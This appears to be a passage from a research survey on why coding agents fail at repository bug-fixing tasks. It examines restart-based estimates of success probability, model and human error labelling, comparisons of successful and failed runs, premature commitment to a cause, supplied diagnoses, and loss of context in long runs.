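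Another option is to let the agent decide when to go back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. The instructions suggest using it when recent actions "contradict earlier verified findings" or rest on an assumption the agent now doubts, and they require a concrete reason each time. In django-15277, the tool would have helped only if the agent had noticed that its new edit was worse than the old one. But even when the agent was wrong to go back, the required reason would help anyone reading the log, because it would point out a revision that the agent might otherwise have made without comment.

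## Comparing runs and restarting them from intermediate steps

Saving a working patch helps only if the agent has written one, and in many failed runs it never does. Annotators who name a decisive step in such a run rely on their own judgement of what went wrong. Researchers can rely less on judgement by restarting the agent from a given step and counting how often it succeeds, or by comparing a failed run with a successful run on the same issue.

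### Estimating the chance of success from each step

The prefix values that Shen and colleagues measure depend on how many steps the agent has left. If hₜ is the history up to step t and the agent may take B steps in total, the value is

V(hₜ) = P(run ends resolved | hₜ, B − t steps left)

V(h₀) is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, and V is 0 at the end of a failed run. The drop at step t, V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), measures how much that step reduced the chance of success. The drops in a failed run add up to V(h₀), counting any rise as a negative drop.

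To restart from a step, the researchers rerun every recorded command up to that step in a fresh container and check that the outputs and files match the record. The agent then receives its original messages up to that step and continues with a new random seed. The researchers add nothing to the history, whereas Wang and colleagues added a message correcting a false claim in their replays. The researchers could rebuild only 70 of 94 runs exactly, mostly because the others printed values that change each time, such as random tokens.

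If k of K continuations succeed, the estimate of V is k/K, with a standard error of

√(V(1 − V)/K)

If the true value at a step is 0.5, the standard error of its estimate is 0.18 with 8 continuations and 0.09 with 32. The standard error of the difference between two such steps is larger, at 0.25 with 8 continuations each and 0.125 with 32.

Running 32 continuations from every step would take too much compute, so the researchers sample unevenly. They begin with 8 continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, every tenth step after that, and the next-to-last step. Where two neighbouring estimates differ by at least 0.25, they test steps in between until they have narrowed the drop to a single step. They then increase the total to 32 continuations for each of the two steps on either side of the largest drop.

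The main agent was Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers measured 47 of its failed runs, on 18 tasks, using 15,576 continuations. That is about 331 per run, and 13 times the 1,200 runs the study started with. They also measured 60 failed runs of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B.

Continuations that start from later steps have fewer steps left, so a falling value can partly reflect running out of steps. The main agent ran out in 31% of its continuations and the smaller model in 58%, which makes the smaller model's results much harder to interpret.

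### Cliffs, erosion and the point of no return

Random variation makes the measured values jump up and down along a run. Shen and colleagues therefore fit a curve that can only stay level or fall, and calculate how concentrated the loss is:

C = largest drop / sum of all drops

A run is a cliff if C is at least 0.5, and an erosion otherwise. For example, if the value falls from 0.6 to 0.5, then to 0.1 and finally to 0, the drops are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, so C is 0.67 and the run is a cliff. The main agent's failures were 17 cliffs and 30 erosions, so in most of them each step accounted for less than half of the loss.

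A run can still recover after its listed point of no return. The definition requires the value to stay low at every later step, but the sampling procedure does not check them all. In one run on the documentation tool Sphinx, the researchers put the point of no return at step 76, yet all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded. The original run had apparently found a way forward that continuations from step 76 rarely found. In 4 of the 47 runs, the listed point of no return comes before the largest drop.

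The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 34 of the 47 runs it came before the agent had edited anything in the repository, and in one more it came at the first edit. A divergence requires an edit, so in about three quarters of these failures the step with the largest drop was probably not a divergence. The agent was most often reading code at that step.

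### A wrong turn eleven steps before the diagnosis

One of the cliffs is a run on matplotlib-25960, a bug in the spacing of subfigures, the panels of a larger figure. The agent confirmed the bug and read the `SubFigure` class. It then wrote that the spacing must be handled in another class, `GridSpec`, and searched for that.

| Step | What happened | Continuations resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The agent read `SubFigure` | 9 of 32 |
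| 6 | It turned to `GridSpec` | 0 of 32 |
| 17 | It first stated the wrong diagnosis in full | 1 of 16 |
| 23 | It made its first edit | Not reported |
| 49 | It ran a test that passed | 0 of 16 |

Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the earliest mistake in a coding agent's run. Three chose step 17 and the fourth, o3, chose step 49. By step 17 the agent already had almost no chance of succeeding, because it had gone wrong at step 6 with a search command that looked harmless.

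An annotator looking for divergence would also start from step 17, where the agent commits to a diagnosis that later edits can be compared with. If the edit at step 23 followed from that diagnosis, the comparison would correctly find no divergence, but it would not show why the run failed. Labels placed on full statements of a diagnosis can therefore be right about consistency but miss an error made earlier. They also miss any change of diagnosis before the agent writes a full statement, such as the move here from one class to another in a single sentence.

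The drop at step 6 is unlikely to be chance. If the two steps had the same true value, all nine successes would come from step 5 about one time in a thousand. But all 32 continuations from step 6 had both the agent's new idea and the search results in their history, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the drop.

It is also unclear how much chance of success the agent had to lose. None of 8 continuations from the start of the run succeeded, nor did any of 8 more in a repeat or any of 24 from the start of another failed run on the same task. The agent had resolved the task in 2 of its 8 original attempts, but its usual success rate is probably well below that. Reading `SubFigure` may have given it a much better chance than usual, which it lost at the next step, but a curve that can only stay level or fall cannot show such a gain.

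A further check gave each continuation a full 100 steps instead of the number left in the original run. The largest drop in this run then moved from step 6 to step 41. The check used only 8 continuations per tested step, so a few lucky successes could have caused this shift. Still, the result suggests that the agent could sometimes recover from the wrong turn if it had enough steps.

### A wrong idea that took twenty steps to do its damage

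The run on sympy-13877, a bug in a library for symbolic mathematics, went wrong more slowly. At step 5, 6 of 8 continuations succeeded. At step 7, the agent mistakenly came to believe that the function `cancel()` was introducing invalid values. Two of the judges marked this step, but 20 of 32 continuations from it still succeeded.

The agent could therefore usually still resolve the task while holding the wrong hypothesis. Its chances of success fell over the next twenty steps as it pursued that hypothesis. Shen and colleagues place the point of no return at step 28. The other two judges marked step 34, where the agent applied its fix. None of the 16 continuations from step 34 succeeded.

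In this run, the agent did not go wrong at any single step. The idea began at step 7 and reached the code at step 34, but most of the loss occurred between those steps. This supports the rule that a hypothesis is not an error while the agent still treats it as tentative. It also shows that the rule is hard to apply, because the measured values don't show when the agent stopped being open to other causes.

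### The largest of many noisy drops

The largest of many noisy measurements tends to be too large. The initial screening of a 75-step run covers 14 steps. Even if the true value were 0.5 at all 14, the largest measured drop between neighbouring ones would average about 0.4.

Shen and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 artificial curves. It identified the shape correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 49% without the fitted curve. For single drops of at least 0.4, it found the right step or one next to it 94% of the time.

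Picking out the step is harder in real runs. When the researchers simulated measuring each of the 47 curves again, the method picked the same step in only 28% of the repeats and came within three steps of its original choice in 47%. Exact matches were more common for cliffs (39%) than for erosions (22%).

Adding continuations around the largest drop reduces the bias but does not remove it, because the 32 continuations include the 8 that made the drop look large. A fairer estimate would use only the new ones. In 34 of the 47 runs, the drop shrank enough with more data that a different drop, measured with fewer continuations, became the largest. The step finally named as the turning point in those runs was therefore not rechecked with added continuations.

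For ten runs, the study gives both the turning point found in the initial screening and the final one. In four of these runs, the two are at least 10 steps apart. In sympy-13877, the turning point moved from step 16 to step 6.

The same bias affected a practical test. The researchers chose points where a fresh start looked better than continuing, then restarted the agent 240 times. It succeeded in 39% of those restarts, below the 45% they had predicted but above the 26% they estimated for continuing. Prefix values therefore help show when a run is likely to fail, even if they often can't identify the exact step.

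### How often model judges found the drop

The four judges gave 188 answers on the 47 failed runs. In 26 they found no mistake, and in the other 162 they named a step. Only 7 of those steps were where Shen and colleagues had located the largest drop. Another 67 came before it and 88 after it, including 43 after the point of no return.

This rate of agreement is low partly because repeating the measurement would often select a different step, so even a perfect judge would often appear to be wrong.

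The researchers also measured the value directly before and after 95 steps that the judges had marked. It did not drop at 64 (67%) and dropped by 0.2 or more at only 4. These measurements do not depend on finding the largest drop, so they are better evidence against the labels. But with 16 continuations on each side, a true drop of 0.1 from around 0.5 would show up as no drop about a third of the time. And if the agent has already lost nearly all its chance of success before a marked step, the value cannot drop much there, even if the step is a real mistake.

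The judges still did better than guessing. For the two best judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the labelled step and the steps just before and after it accounted for an average of 16% of a run's total loss, against 4% for a step picked at random. Those two also flagged a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. They agreed on 52 of 57 runs, so their agreement adds little confirmation. One human annotator labelled 30 of the failed runs and named a step in 23 of them. Two of those 23 labels matched the largest drop.

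A judge may be right that a step contains an error even if the error did little harm. An edit that contradicts the diagnosis is a divergence whether or not the agent could still recover from it. The measurements show that the judges' labels do not reliably identify where a run was lost, but these measurements do not test whether the judges can recognise an inconsistency.

### Auditing a successful and a failed attempt

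An approach that takes fewer resources is to find where a successful and a failed run on the same issue diverge. In an audit of this kind, the *SWE-Trail* researchers had GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, attempt 300 issues five times each. On 51 issues, some attempts succeeded and others failed. The researchers excluded eight of these because the failed attempt had ended in a timeout or technical fault, which left 43.

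For each issue, the comparison used the successful and failed attempts that looked most alike. The similarity score gave the most weight to how closely the two sequences of actions matched, and some to overlap in the files the agents explored and changed.

A model then audited each pair in two stages. In the first, it read both complete logs, was told which attempt had succeeded, and looked for the earliest lasting difference that might have affected the outcome. In the second, the outcomes were hidden, and it saw only the information each agent had before that point and the action each was about to take. It judged whether the two situations were comparable and whether both actions were reasonable. It made these judgments twice, with the order of the attempts reversed the second time.

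GLM-5.1 found such a decision point in 31 of the 43 issues, and GPT-5.6 Sol found one in 26. These counts include issues where the model's answer was yes in only one of the two orders. Both models found one in the same 20 issues, but about 19 would be expected by chance (31 × 26 / 43), and Cohen's kappa was only 0.13. The audit therefore gives little reason to trust either model's answer on any particular issue.

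They agreed more often on whether a meaningful difference existed, giving the same answer for 40 of the 43 issues. GLM-5.1 located a difference in 40 issues and sorted the differences by type.

| What differed | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis about the bug | 3 |
| The implementation of the fix | 25 |
| How the agent checked its work | 12 |

By this count, successful and failed attempts seldom differed first in their hypothesis. The audit probably excluded many pairs that did, because it deliberately chose similar attempts and agents with different hypotheses tend to open different files. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the restart experiments, where the largest loss usually came while the agent was still reading. GPT-5.6 Sol's breakdown is not reported, and the two models agreed on the type of difference in only 26 of the pairs where both located one.

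An implementation difference could arise because one agent's edits diverged from the shared diagnosis, or because both agents attempted the same fix and one introduced a bug. The audit did not compare either agent's edits with its stated diagnosis, so the 25 pairs are only candidate cases of divergence.

### Aligning the actions of two runs

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of a model's judgement to compare runs. Its tool, TraceProbe, classifies each step as one of nine types of action, such as reading a file, writing a file or running a command. It also records the action's target and effect, for example whether the command failed or a later edit overwrote the change.

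To align two runs, TraceProbe finds the longest sequence of matching actions that occurs in the same order in both. Other actions may come between them. Let L(i, j) be the length of that sequence for the first i actions of one run and the first j of the other. The standard calculation is

L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if actions i and j match, and otherwise the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1)

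with L equal to 0 when either run has no actions. Two actions match if their types, targets and effects are compatible. The tool groups the remaining unmatched or reordered actions into blocks, which show where the runs differ.

Suppose a successful run on the constructed bookkeeping task reads the code, edits `add`, edits `import_csv` and passes the tests. The failed run reads the code, edits `add`, edits `total` and fails the tests. If each function is in its own file, the alignment shows that the failed run never edited `import_csv`. This is useful because when an agent drops a diagnosis, there is no step to label. But if all three functions are in one file, TraceProbe may match the edit to `total` with the edit to `import_csv`, because it identifies edits by file. A separate comparison by function can catch the missing edit.

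Shu and colleagues ran five combinations of a model and a scaffold (Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode) on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 2,500 runs. They then compared failed runs with successful runs of the same task from another combination. The next table shows how often runs with the same model differed noticeably. The "all" column includes successful runs as well as failed ones.

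| Model and scaffolds | What differed | All comparisons | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex and OpenCode | Files searched, read or edited | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| | Repeated rewrites and failed actions | 31.4% | 37.6% |
| | Dead ends and order of work | 47.0% | 57.4% |
| Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and OpenCode | Files searched, read or edited | 18.6% | 38.5% |
| | Repeated rewrites and failed actions | 13.2% | 15.4% |
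| | Dead ends and order of work | 13.6% | 38.5% |

With GPT-5.4, failed runs worked on different files in 95% of comparisons, but the figure for all comparisons was 93%, so this difference does little to explain failure. The two scaffolds lead the model to search differently. The contrast is more informative with Opus 4.6, where failed runs differed about twice as often in the files they worked on and almost three times as often in dead ends and order of work.

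When OpenCode ran different models, failed runs differed in their choice of functions in only 17% to 20% of the comparisons that could be made. In the other comparisons, the failed runs apparently reached much the same functions. This fits the earlier finding that stronger models often fail after locating the code that needs changing.

The first difference between functions came a median of about 20 steps before the failed run ended. It could help a reader decide where to start inspecting a log, but Shu and colleagues stress that it does not prove why the run failed. Two successful runs can also differ greatly. On one task in the pytest project, Claude Code succeeded in 10 steps and OpenCode in 49.

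The choice of successful run also affects the result. For the GPT-5.4 comparisons, the researchers replaced the usual reference run with the shortest successful run. This changed the rating for files in under 1% of cases, but it changed the rating for rewrites and failed actions in 22%. A difference in how often an agent rewrote its code may therefore depend more on the comparison run than on the failure.

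### Connecting a costly step to a divergence

Neither method checks whether an edit follows from the agent's diagnosis. TraceProbe's alignment doesn't use what the agent wrote about the bug. A drop in prefix value marks a step that lowered the agent's chance of success, but that step may be a wrong diagnosis, an unlucky search or a slip. An agent with no chance of success left can also contradict its diagnosis without a further drop, and an agent with a wrong diagnosis may improve its chances by departing from it.

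Restarts could measure how much a divergence lowers the agent's chance of success if researchers also read the continuations. In the constructed log, they could restart the agent many times from the end of step 5, after the misspelled edit to `add`. Some continuations would correct the spelling, and others would rewrite `total` despite the earlier statement that it was correct. All of them would share the same history and differ only by chance in what the agent did next. If the continuations that corrected the spelling succeeded much more often, the difference in success rates would show how much contradicting the diagnosis at that step reduced the chance of success.

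This comparison would require enough continuations of each kind, and a reader would have to sort them by their next edit without knowing which succeeded. It would still need far fewer runs than measuring a whole curve, because the researchers would already know which step to test.

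## Premature commitment to a cause or a fix

In most of the failed runs that Shen and colleagues restarted, the largest drop in the agent's chance of success came before its first edit. One possible reason is premature commitment, where the agent settles on the first plausible cause or fix and stops looking for alternatives. This could explain many wrong patches, but it explains fewer divergences between diagnosis and edit, because an agent that settles on a wrong cause and edits accordingly, as may have happened in matplotlib-25960, is still following its diagnosis.

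### What early commitment would look like in a log

Early commitment can cause an agent's edit to depart from its diagnosis in two ways. The agent may choose an edit before it has worked out the cause of the bug, then keep that edit even though it does not address the cause the agent later states. Or it may edit according to its first diagnosis, then change the diagnosis on new evidence without changing the edit.

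| What the agent commits to | What the log shows | Step labels |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong cause | It states the cause, makes a matching edit and never reconsiders | Wrong diagnosis, faithfully implemented (no divergence) |
| An edit, before any diagnosis | It edits first, later states a cause that needs a different edit, and submits the first edit | No label at the edit, then a dropped diagnosis at submission |
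| An edit, after a diagnosis | It edits for cause A, announces that a test result points to cause B, and submits the edit for A | Announced revision, then a dropped diagnosis at submission |

If the agent extends the old edit before submitting, that step may also count as a contradiction.

In both kinds of divergence, the edit comes before the diagnosis it conflicts with. Annotators could record which came first and treat early commitment as a possible explanation only when the edit did. In the constructed log, the agent rewrote `total` at step 6, two steps after it had called the function correct, so early commitment does not explain that contradiction. It could explain the silent revision at step 8, where the agent blamed an old file for a test failure caused by the new `total` instead of reconsidering its edit.

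An agent that chooses an edit first and then writes a diagnosis to justify it can be hard to catch, because the diagnosis and the edit in the log agree. Esakkiraja and colleagues produced something similar when they pushed a model towards a tool call and the model wrote a justification for it. Agents could therefore often commit to a fix early even if their edits rarely diverge from their diagnoses.

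In a milder case, the agent also makes the right edit for its new diagnosis but doesn't remove the old edit. If the agent in the constructed log had left its number conversion from step 2 in place, the patch would have contained code for a diagnosis it had abandoned. This may explain some of the unnecessary code that Goel and colleagues found in agents' patches.

### How often agents leave the first files they open

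*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents diagnose 120 real bugs in 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. The agent receives a bug report and the faulty code, and has to name the blocks of code that caused the failure, but does not write a fix.

The researchers describe a recurring problem they call tunnel vision. In one bug in ZooKeeper, a coordination service, a restarted server ended up with data that the other servers lacked. The bug report was mostly about how servers elect a leader, so agents often searched only the election code and built a coherent explanation from it. The fault was in the method that shuts a server down, which kept old data in memory. Two runs of GPT-5.3-Codex began with similar searches, but only one also searched for "shutdown", and that run found the fault.

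Jiang and colleagues measured how often agents recover from a poor start by counting "late recoveries", runs in which none of the files in the final diagnosis was among the first two source files the agent inspected. They found 26 in 124 runs (21.0%), including 9 in the 80 successful runs (11.25%). They conclude that agents rarely revise their first hypothesis.

The 21% rate of late recovery does not establish this, because an agent whose first guess is right has no reason to leave it. Of the 120 bug reports, 70 name a method, file or class that contains the fault. If an agent opened the right file among its first two for all of these reports and for half of the other 50, it would start in the right place 79% of the time. Even if it then abandoned every wrong start and found the right file, its rate of late recovery would be only 21%, the same as the observed rate.

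A better measure would be the share of poor starts from which the agent recovered, but the published counts barely narrow it down. If we assume for simplicity that each diagnosis names one file and that a successful run eventually names the right one, then the 9 successful late recoveries began with the wrong file, as did an unknown number of the 44 unsuccessful runs. The recovery rate could be anywhere from 17% (9 of 53) to 100% (9 of 9).

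Leaving the first files often did not help. In the same counts, 9 of the 26 late recoveries succeeded (35%), compared with 71 of the other 98 runs (72%). The runs that moved on were probably on harder bugs, so this does not mean that agents should stay where they start. But "recovery" is a misleading name for this category, because most of its runs failed.

The measure also works only at the file level. An agent can change its mind about the cause without leaving a file, or open two files to get oriented before it forms any hypothesis. Jiang and colleagues say that the measure does not prove an agent backtracked. Most of the runs came from OpenCode, a scaffold they tested mainly with older models, so newer models may behave differently.

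Most importantly for divergence, these agents never edited the code, so the measure shows only how narrowly they searched.

However, agents in Wei's corpus often gave up a hypothesis before the run ended, although having to declare each one may have encouraged them to reconsider.

### Reading before editing

If agents often commit to an edit too early, those that read more code before their first edit should do better. *Beyond Resolution Rates* compared 19 agents, each pairing a model with a scaffold, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Agents that made their first edit later resolved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect), while those that spent more of their first ten steps editing resolved fewer (−0.78). Agents that devoted more of their steps to checking their work also did better (0.50).

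Every agent attempted essentially the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty do not explain the correlations. But model strength is still a serious confounder. Claude 3 Opus, an old model, typically edited at once and resolved 15% of the tasks, whereas the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 typically waited about nine steps before editing and resolved more than 78%. The newer model may simply be better at investigating and repairing bugs.

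The researchers illustrate the difference with two SWE-agent runs on a Django task. Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 edited the code repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests. GPT-4 started editing with less preparation, but more reading might not have prevented the syntax errors.

For each of the 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when the researchers compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. They did not report a same-task comparison for the timing of the first edit, so the correlation of 0.68 could also weaken or reverse in one.

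Each agent made its first edit at about the same step regardless of the size of the fix. In OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet first edited at about step 9.5 whether the developers' patch was short or long. Early editing in these data therefore mostly reflects the agent's general pattern and does not show that it committed to a cause too soon on a particular bug. A fairer test would compare many runs of one model on one task to see whether runs with later first edits succeed more often.

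On django-15098, one of the 12 short tasks that no agent solved, the best agent wrote a correct fix and then abandoned it, so it would have done better to commit sooner.

### Supplying a diagnosis before the repair

An experiment that changes what the agent knows gives stronger evidence than a correlation. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) added a diagnosis to the bug report before the agent started work. Their tool, FORECAST, creates the diagnosis by running tests, without a language model.

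The tool runs the tests that fail because of the bug and a selection of tests that pass. It records details such as which functions the program calls, which conditions are true and how values compare. At each function that both kinds of test reach, it looks for the detail that best separates failing from passing runs. Its score is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

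TP and FN are the numbers of failing observations with and without the detail, and FP and TN are the same counts for passing observations. If a detail is present in both of two failing observations and one of four passing ones, its score is (2 × 3 − 1 × 0) / √(3 × 2 × 4 × 3), or about 0.71. The tool normally keeps up to ten details that score at least 0.6 and lists them in the order the program reaches them. The researchers call this list a cause chain, although they do not test whether one item causes the next.

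They tested the chain with five agents and two models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Across the agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 resolved 70.9% of the tasks with the chain and 48.5% without it. For Qwen3.5, the shares were 56.1% and 31.2%. Every agent improved significantly with both models.

For two agents, they also replaced the chain with other information. The next table shows the results for mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.5. The first row and the row for the complete chain are averages of three runs.

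| Added to the bug report | Tasks resolved, of 300 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 118.0 |
| The chain from another bug in the same project | 119 |
| Only the locations in the chain | 125 |
| The ten methods most associated with the failing tests | 126 |
| The chain's items in random order | 150 |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 |
| The complete chain | 198.3 |
| The complete chain and the test output | 234 |

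Giving agents the locations alone produced only 9% of the chain's benefit. Agents benefited much more from learning what the program does at those locations and in what order. This fits the earlier finding that agents often reach the right code and still write a bad patch.

The diagnosis also contains information that an agent would not normally have, because the failing tests are the developers' own, and the benchmark later uses them to judge the patch. The output of these tests alone recovered 40% of the benefit. Access to the tests cannot explain all of the benefit, because RepairAgent runs them with or without the chain, and adding the chain still raised the number of tasks it resolved with Claude Haiku 4.5 from 133 to 268.

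### Chains that contain no cause near the fault

Smytzek and colleagues examined the chains for a sample of 50 resolved runs each from mini-SWE-agent and RepairAgent. The chain contained something on the way to the fault in 16 of the mini-SWE-agent runs and 12 of the RepairAgent runs. In another 9 runs from each agent, it pointed to a different part of a file that the developers had changed. In the remaining 25 mini-SWE-agent runs and 29 RepairAgent runs, it contained nothing near the fault.

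These samples alone do not show that such chains help. Mini-SWE-agent had already resolved 30 of its 50 sampled tasks without any chain, so all 25 distant chains could belong to those 30 tasks. RepairAgent had already resolved 26 of its 50, so at least 3 of its 29 distant chains must belong to newly resolved tasks. One researcher made these judgements and knew which runs had received the chain.

A comparison across all 300 tasks is more convincing. The share of resolved attempts rose by 23.7 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26.6 with Qwen3.5 when the chain included a file that the developers had changed. It still rose by 20.7 and 22.8 points, respectively, when the chain included no such file.

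A chain can be useful without naming the fault because it describes the path to it. The researchers illustrate this with a small calculator in which subtraction mistakenly adds. The chain leaves out the faulty line because a passing test, 1 − 0, also runs it and gets the right answer. But the chain shows that only a failing run evaluates a subtraction inside a multiplication, which points to the subtraction code. Even a chain further from the fault can show the agent which parts of the program the failure involves, so that it can rule out others.

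The chain might also help a model remember a fix it saw in training, which the researchers cannot rule out because the tasks are public. But adding a detailed technical description is not enough to help, since a chain from another bug in the same project had almost no effect.

That last result counts against the simplest version of the commitment explanation, in which agents seize on the first plausible cause they find. If that were right, adding another bug's diagnosis to the end of the report before they started work should have misled them and lowered their success rate. But mini-SWE-agent resolved 119 tasks with the wrong diagnosis and an average of 118.0 without one. For RepairAgent, the numbers were 54 and 51.7. The agents may have recognised that the added diagnosis had nothing to do with the report, and a wrong diagnosis of the right bug could be more likely to mislead them.

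Jiang and colleagues tried something closer to this in a small pilot on six bugs. They gave a repair agent no diagnosis, a diagnosis that missed all the faulty code, or one that included all of it, with 18 attempts per condition.

| Diagnosis supplied | Edited the right file | Edited the faulty block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Missed the faulty code | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Included all the faulty code | 11 of 18 | 9 of 18 |

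The bad diagnosis may have led the agent away from the fault, but a split as uneven as 0 against 2 would occur by chance about half the time. The good diagnosis made a larger difference, but in half of the attempts with it, the agent edited none of the faulty code that the diagnosis had identified. Some of these edits may have been reasonable repairs elsewhere, and others may have departed from the diagnosis. The researchers' counts do not distinguish the two because they compared the patches with the developers' fix, not with the diagnosis.

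The cause-chain study has a similar gap. In 48 cases across both models, an agent failed with the chain on a task it had resolved without it. In 15 of these, the agent fixed only part of the problem, such as one of two affected methods. If its diagnosis had named both methods, the edit departed from the diagnosis, but Smytzek and colleagues did not check what the agent had written.

Their experiment also can't show whether agents fail because they commit too early or because they never find the evidence they need, since a diagnosis supplied at the start would help in either case. Researchers could give some agents the diagnosis at the start and others the same diagnosis just after their first edit. If the late diagnosis helped much less, even with enough steps left to use it, that would suggest that agents stick to what they have already decided.

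### Making the agent state its hypothesis

An agent could also investigate the cause on its own but be required to write it down before editing. RepairAgent works somewhat like this, since it states and revises hypotheses about the bug. It had the lowest misalignment rate in Bouzenia and Pradel's study, but the three agents differed in many other ways, and RepairAgent's thoughts were often vague.

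RepairAgent also writes hypotheses, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no cause chain it resolved only 44.3% of the tasks in the study by Smytzek and colleagues, while the three other agents that plan their own steps resolved between 53% and 60%. With the chain it resolved 89.3%, the highest rate of all. The researchers suggest that its cycle of hypotheses and tests suits it to using a diagnosis, but RepairAgent also had the advantage of running the tests that decide whether a task counts as resolved.

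Longer instructions about how to work may add little for a strong model. According to *Beyond Resolution Rates*, SWE-agent gives its model about 350 characters of instructions, while OpenHands gives 5,602 and prescribes eight phases of work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 19.4 percentage points more tasks in OpenHands than in SWE-agent, but Claude 4 Sonnet resolved only 3.8 points more. The scaffolds also have different tools, so the instructions may not have caused either gain.

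Jiang and colleagues propose keeping the evidence for each hypothesis in a separate context, so that evidence for one does not crowd out the others. They also suggest having a second agent check whether the diagnosis explains the failure from beginning to end. Their benchmark does not test either recommendation.

Dividing the work among several agents might preserve more alternatives, but it can also make the reasoning more likely to drift. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of repairing 19 security flaws in Java programs. Claude Code, a general coding agent, repaired 16, while the best specialized patching system, which used several agents, repaired 13. The researchers report that multi-agent designs carry a greater risk of "reasoning drift" on complex tasks. They judged a patch by whether it stopped the crash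 and passed the project's tests, which does not show whether it followed from a diagnosis.

A direct test would run the same model on the same tasks under three conditions: its usual instructions, a requirement to write a diagnosis before the first edit, and a requirement to name two possible causes and an observation that would distinguish them. A reader who doesn't know the condition or the outcome would then judge whether each edit follows from the latest diagnosis before it.

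An edit can be counted as diverging from a diagnosis only if the agent stated one. Requiring a diagnosis could therefore increase the number of recorded divergences even if the agent's edits became more consistent. Researchers should compare the share of edits that conflict with the diagnosis among those that follow one, and report separately how many edits had no diagnosis before them.

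## Loss of context in long runs

An agent that states the right diagnosis at step 5 may no longer be using it at step 40. By then the model has read thousands of lines of code and test output, and the scaffold may have shortened the history to fit the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Loss of context could explain all three forms of divergence. It fits silent revision particularly well, because an agent that has lost track of its diagnosis can't announce a change to it.

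### Three explanations with different predictions

"Context loss" can mean three different things, and each predicts a different pattern in the logs.

| What happened to the diagnosis | When divergence should become more common |
|---|---|
| The scaffold cut it from the model's input or left it out of a summary | Abruptly, right after the cut or summary |
| It is still in the input, but the model makes little use of it | Gradually, as the distance between diagnosis and edit grows |
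| It is still in the input, but newer material draws the agent away | As irrelevant text builds up, even at the same distance |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes missing context from context obscured by irrelevant history. It also warns that a summary may have played no part in a failure that follows it. Runs long enough to need a summary tend to be on harder bugs, so a higher failure rate after summaries is weak evidence that they cause failures.

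The distance between the diagnosis and the edit usually grows along with the amount of irrelevant text, so the last two explanations are hard to separate in ordinary logs. An experiment could separate them by inserting the same amount of text between the two steps in every run, with relevant text in some runs and irrelevant text in others.

### What the model could still read

The log records every step of a run, but the model's input may omit earlier ones. If an annotator compares an edit at step 40 with a diagnosis from step 5, the diagnosis may no longer have been in the input when the model made the edit. The edit still departs from the diagnosis, but researchers would need to reconstruct the model's input at step 40 to explain why.

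Scaffolds have different rules for shortening a long history. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI all have a language model summarise the history once it passes a set length. OpenCode deletes old tool output first, then summarises. Of the five, only Gemini CLI checks whether its summary lost critical information.

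A reasoning model can lose a diagnosis even in a short run. Lian, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-AGILE* that scaffolds often discard the native chain of thought after each step and keep only a short description and the action. If the model worked out the cause only in its chain of thought, the diagnosis is missing from its input at the next step.

An agent has to write a summary before it knows which details it will need, a weakness that *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) analyses formally. Each later summary builds on the previous one and can only lose more detail. The agent can recover lost facts about the code by rereading it, but it can't recover its own lost reasoning that way.

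Choosing when to summarise may help. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains an agent to make this choice itself, for example by summarising after it has found the cause and before it starts the fix. *CliffCompaction* (2026) avoids repeated summaries by keeping the model's recent text word for word and eventually discarding it, so a recent diagnosis keeps its exact wording but an old one is lost entirely.

### Run length and lost fixes

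If long histories make agents lose track of a fix, longer runs should contain more lost fixes. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coherence Collapse* by comparing run length, in steps, with two of their labels across their 914 edit-quality failures. The labels were Confused Thrashing (repeated edits that never came close to the reference patch) and Near-Correct Corrupted (an edit that came close, in a run that still failed).

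| Label | Shortest quarter of runs | Longest quarter of runs | Rank correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused Thrashing | 10.5% | 52.9% | 0.34 |
| Near-Correct Corrupted | 10–11% | 10–11% | 0.001 |
| Either | 21.7% | 63.7% | 0.32 |

Thrashing is more common in longer runs, and it may well cause the length rather than result from it. The label requires at least three edits, and an agent usually reads code or runs a test between edits, so a short run has little room for thrashing. A hard bug could also cause both the failed edits and the extra steps. Kim and colleagues think thrashing probably causes the length, but they acknowledge that they can't determine the direction of causation from their data.

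The analysis pools all seven models, so differences between them may add to the correlation. GPT-5 averaged 31 tool calls per task and Qwen3-32B averaged 44. The two labels together covered 31% to 33% of edit-quality failures for the GPT-5 models and 48.5% for Qwen3-32B. A better test would compare runs of a single model and use only the length of the history before each run's first edit, which later thrashing cannot increase.

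The share of failures labeled Near-Correct Corrupted is no larger among longer failures. It should be larger if agents lost good fixes because their histories had grown too long, so this is evidence against length as the cause.

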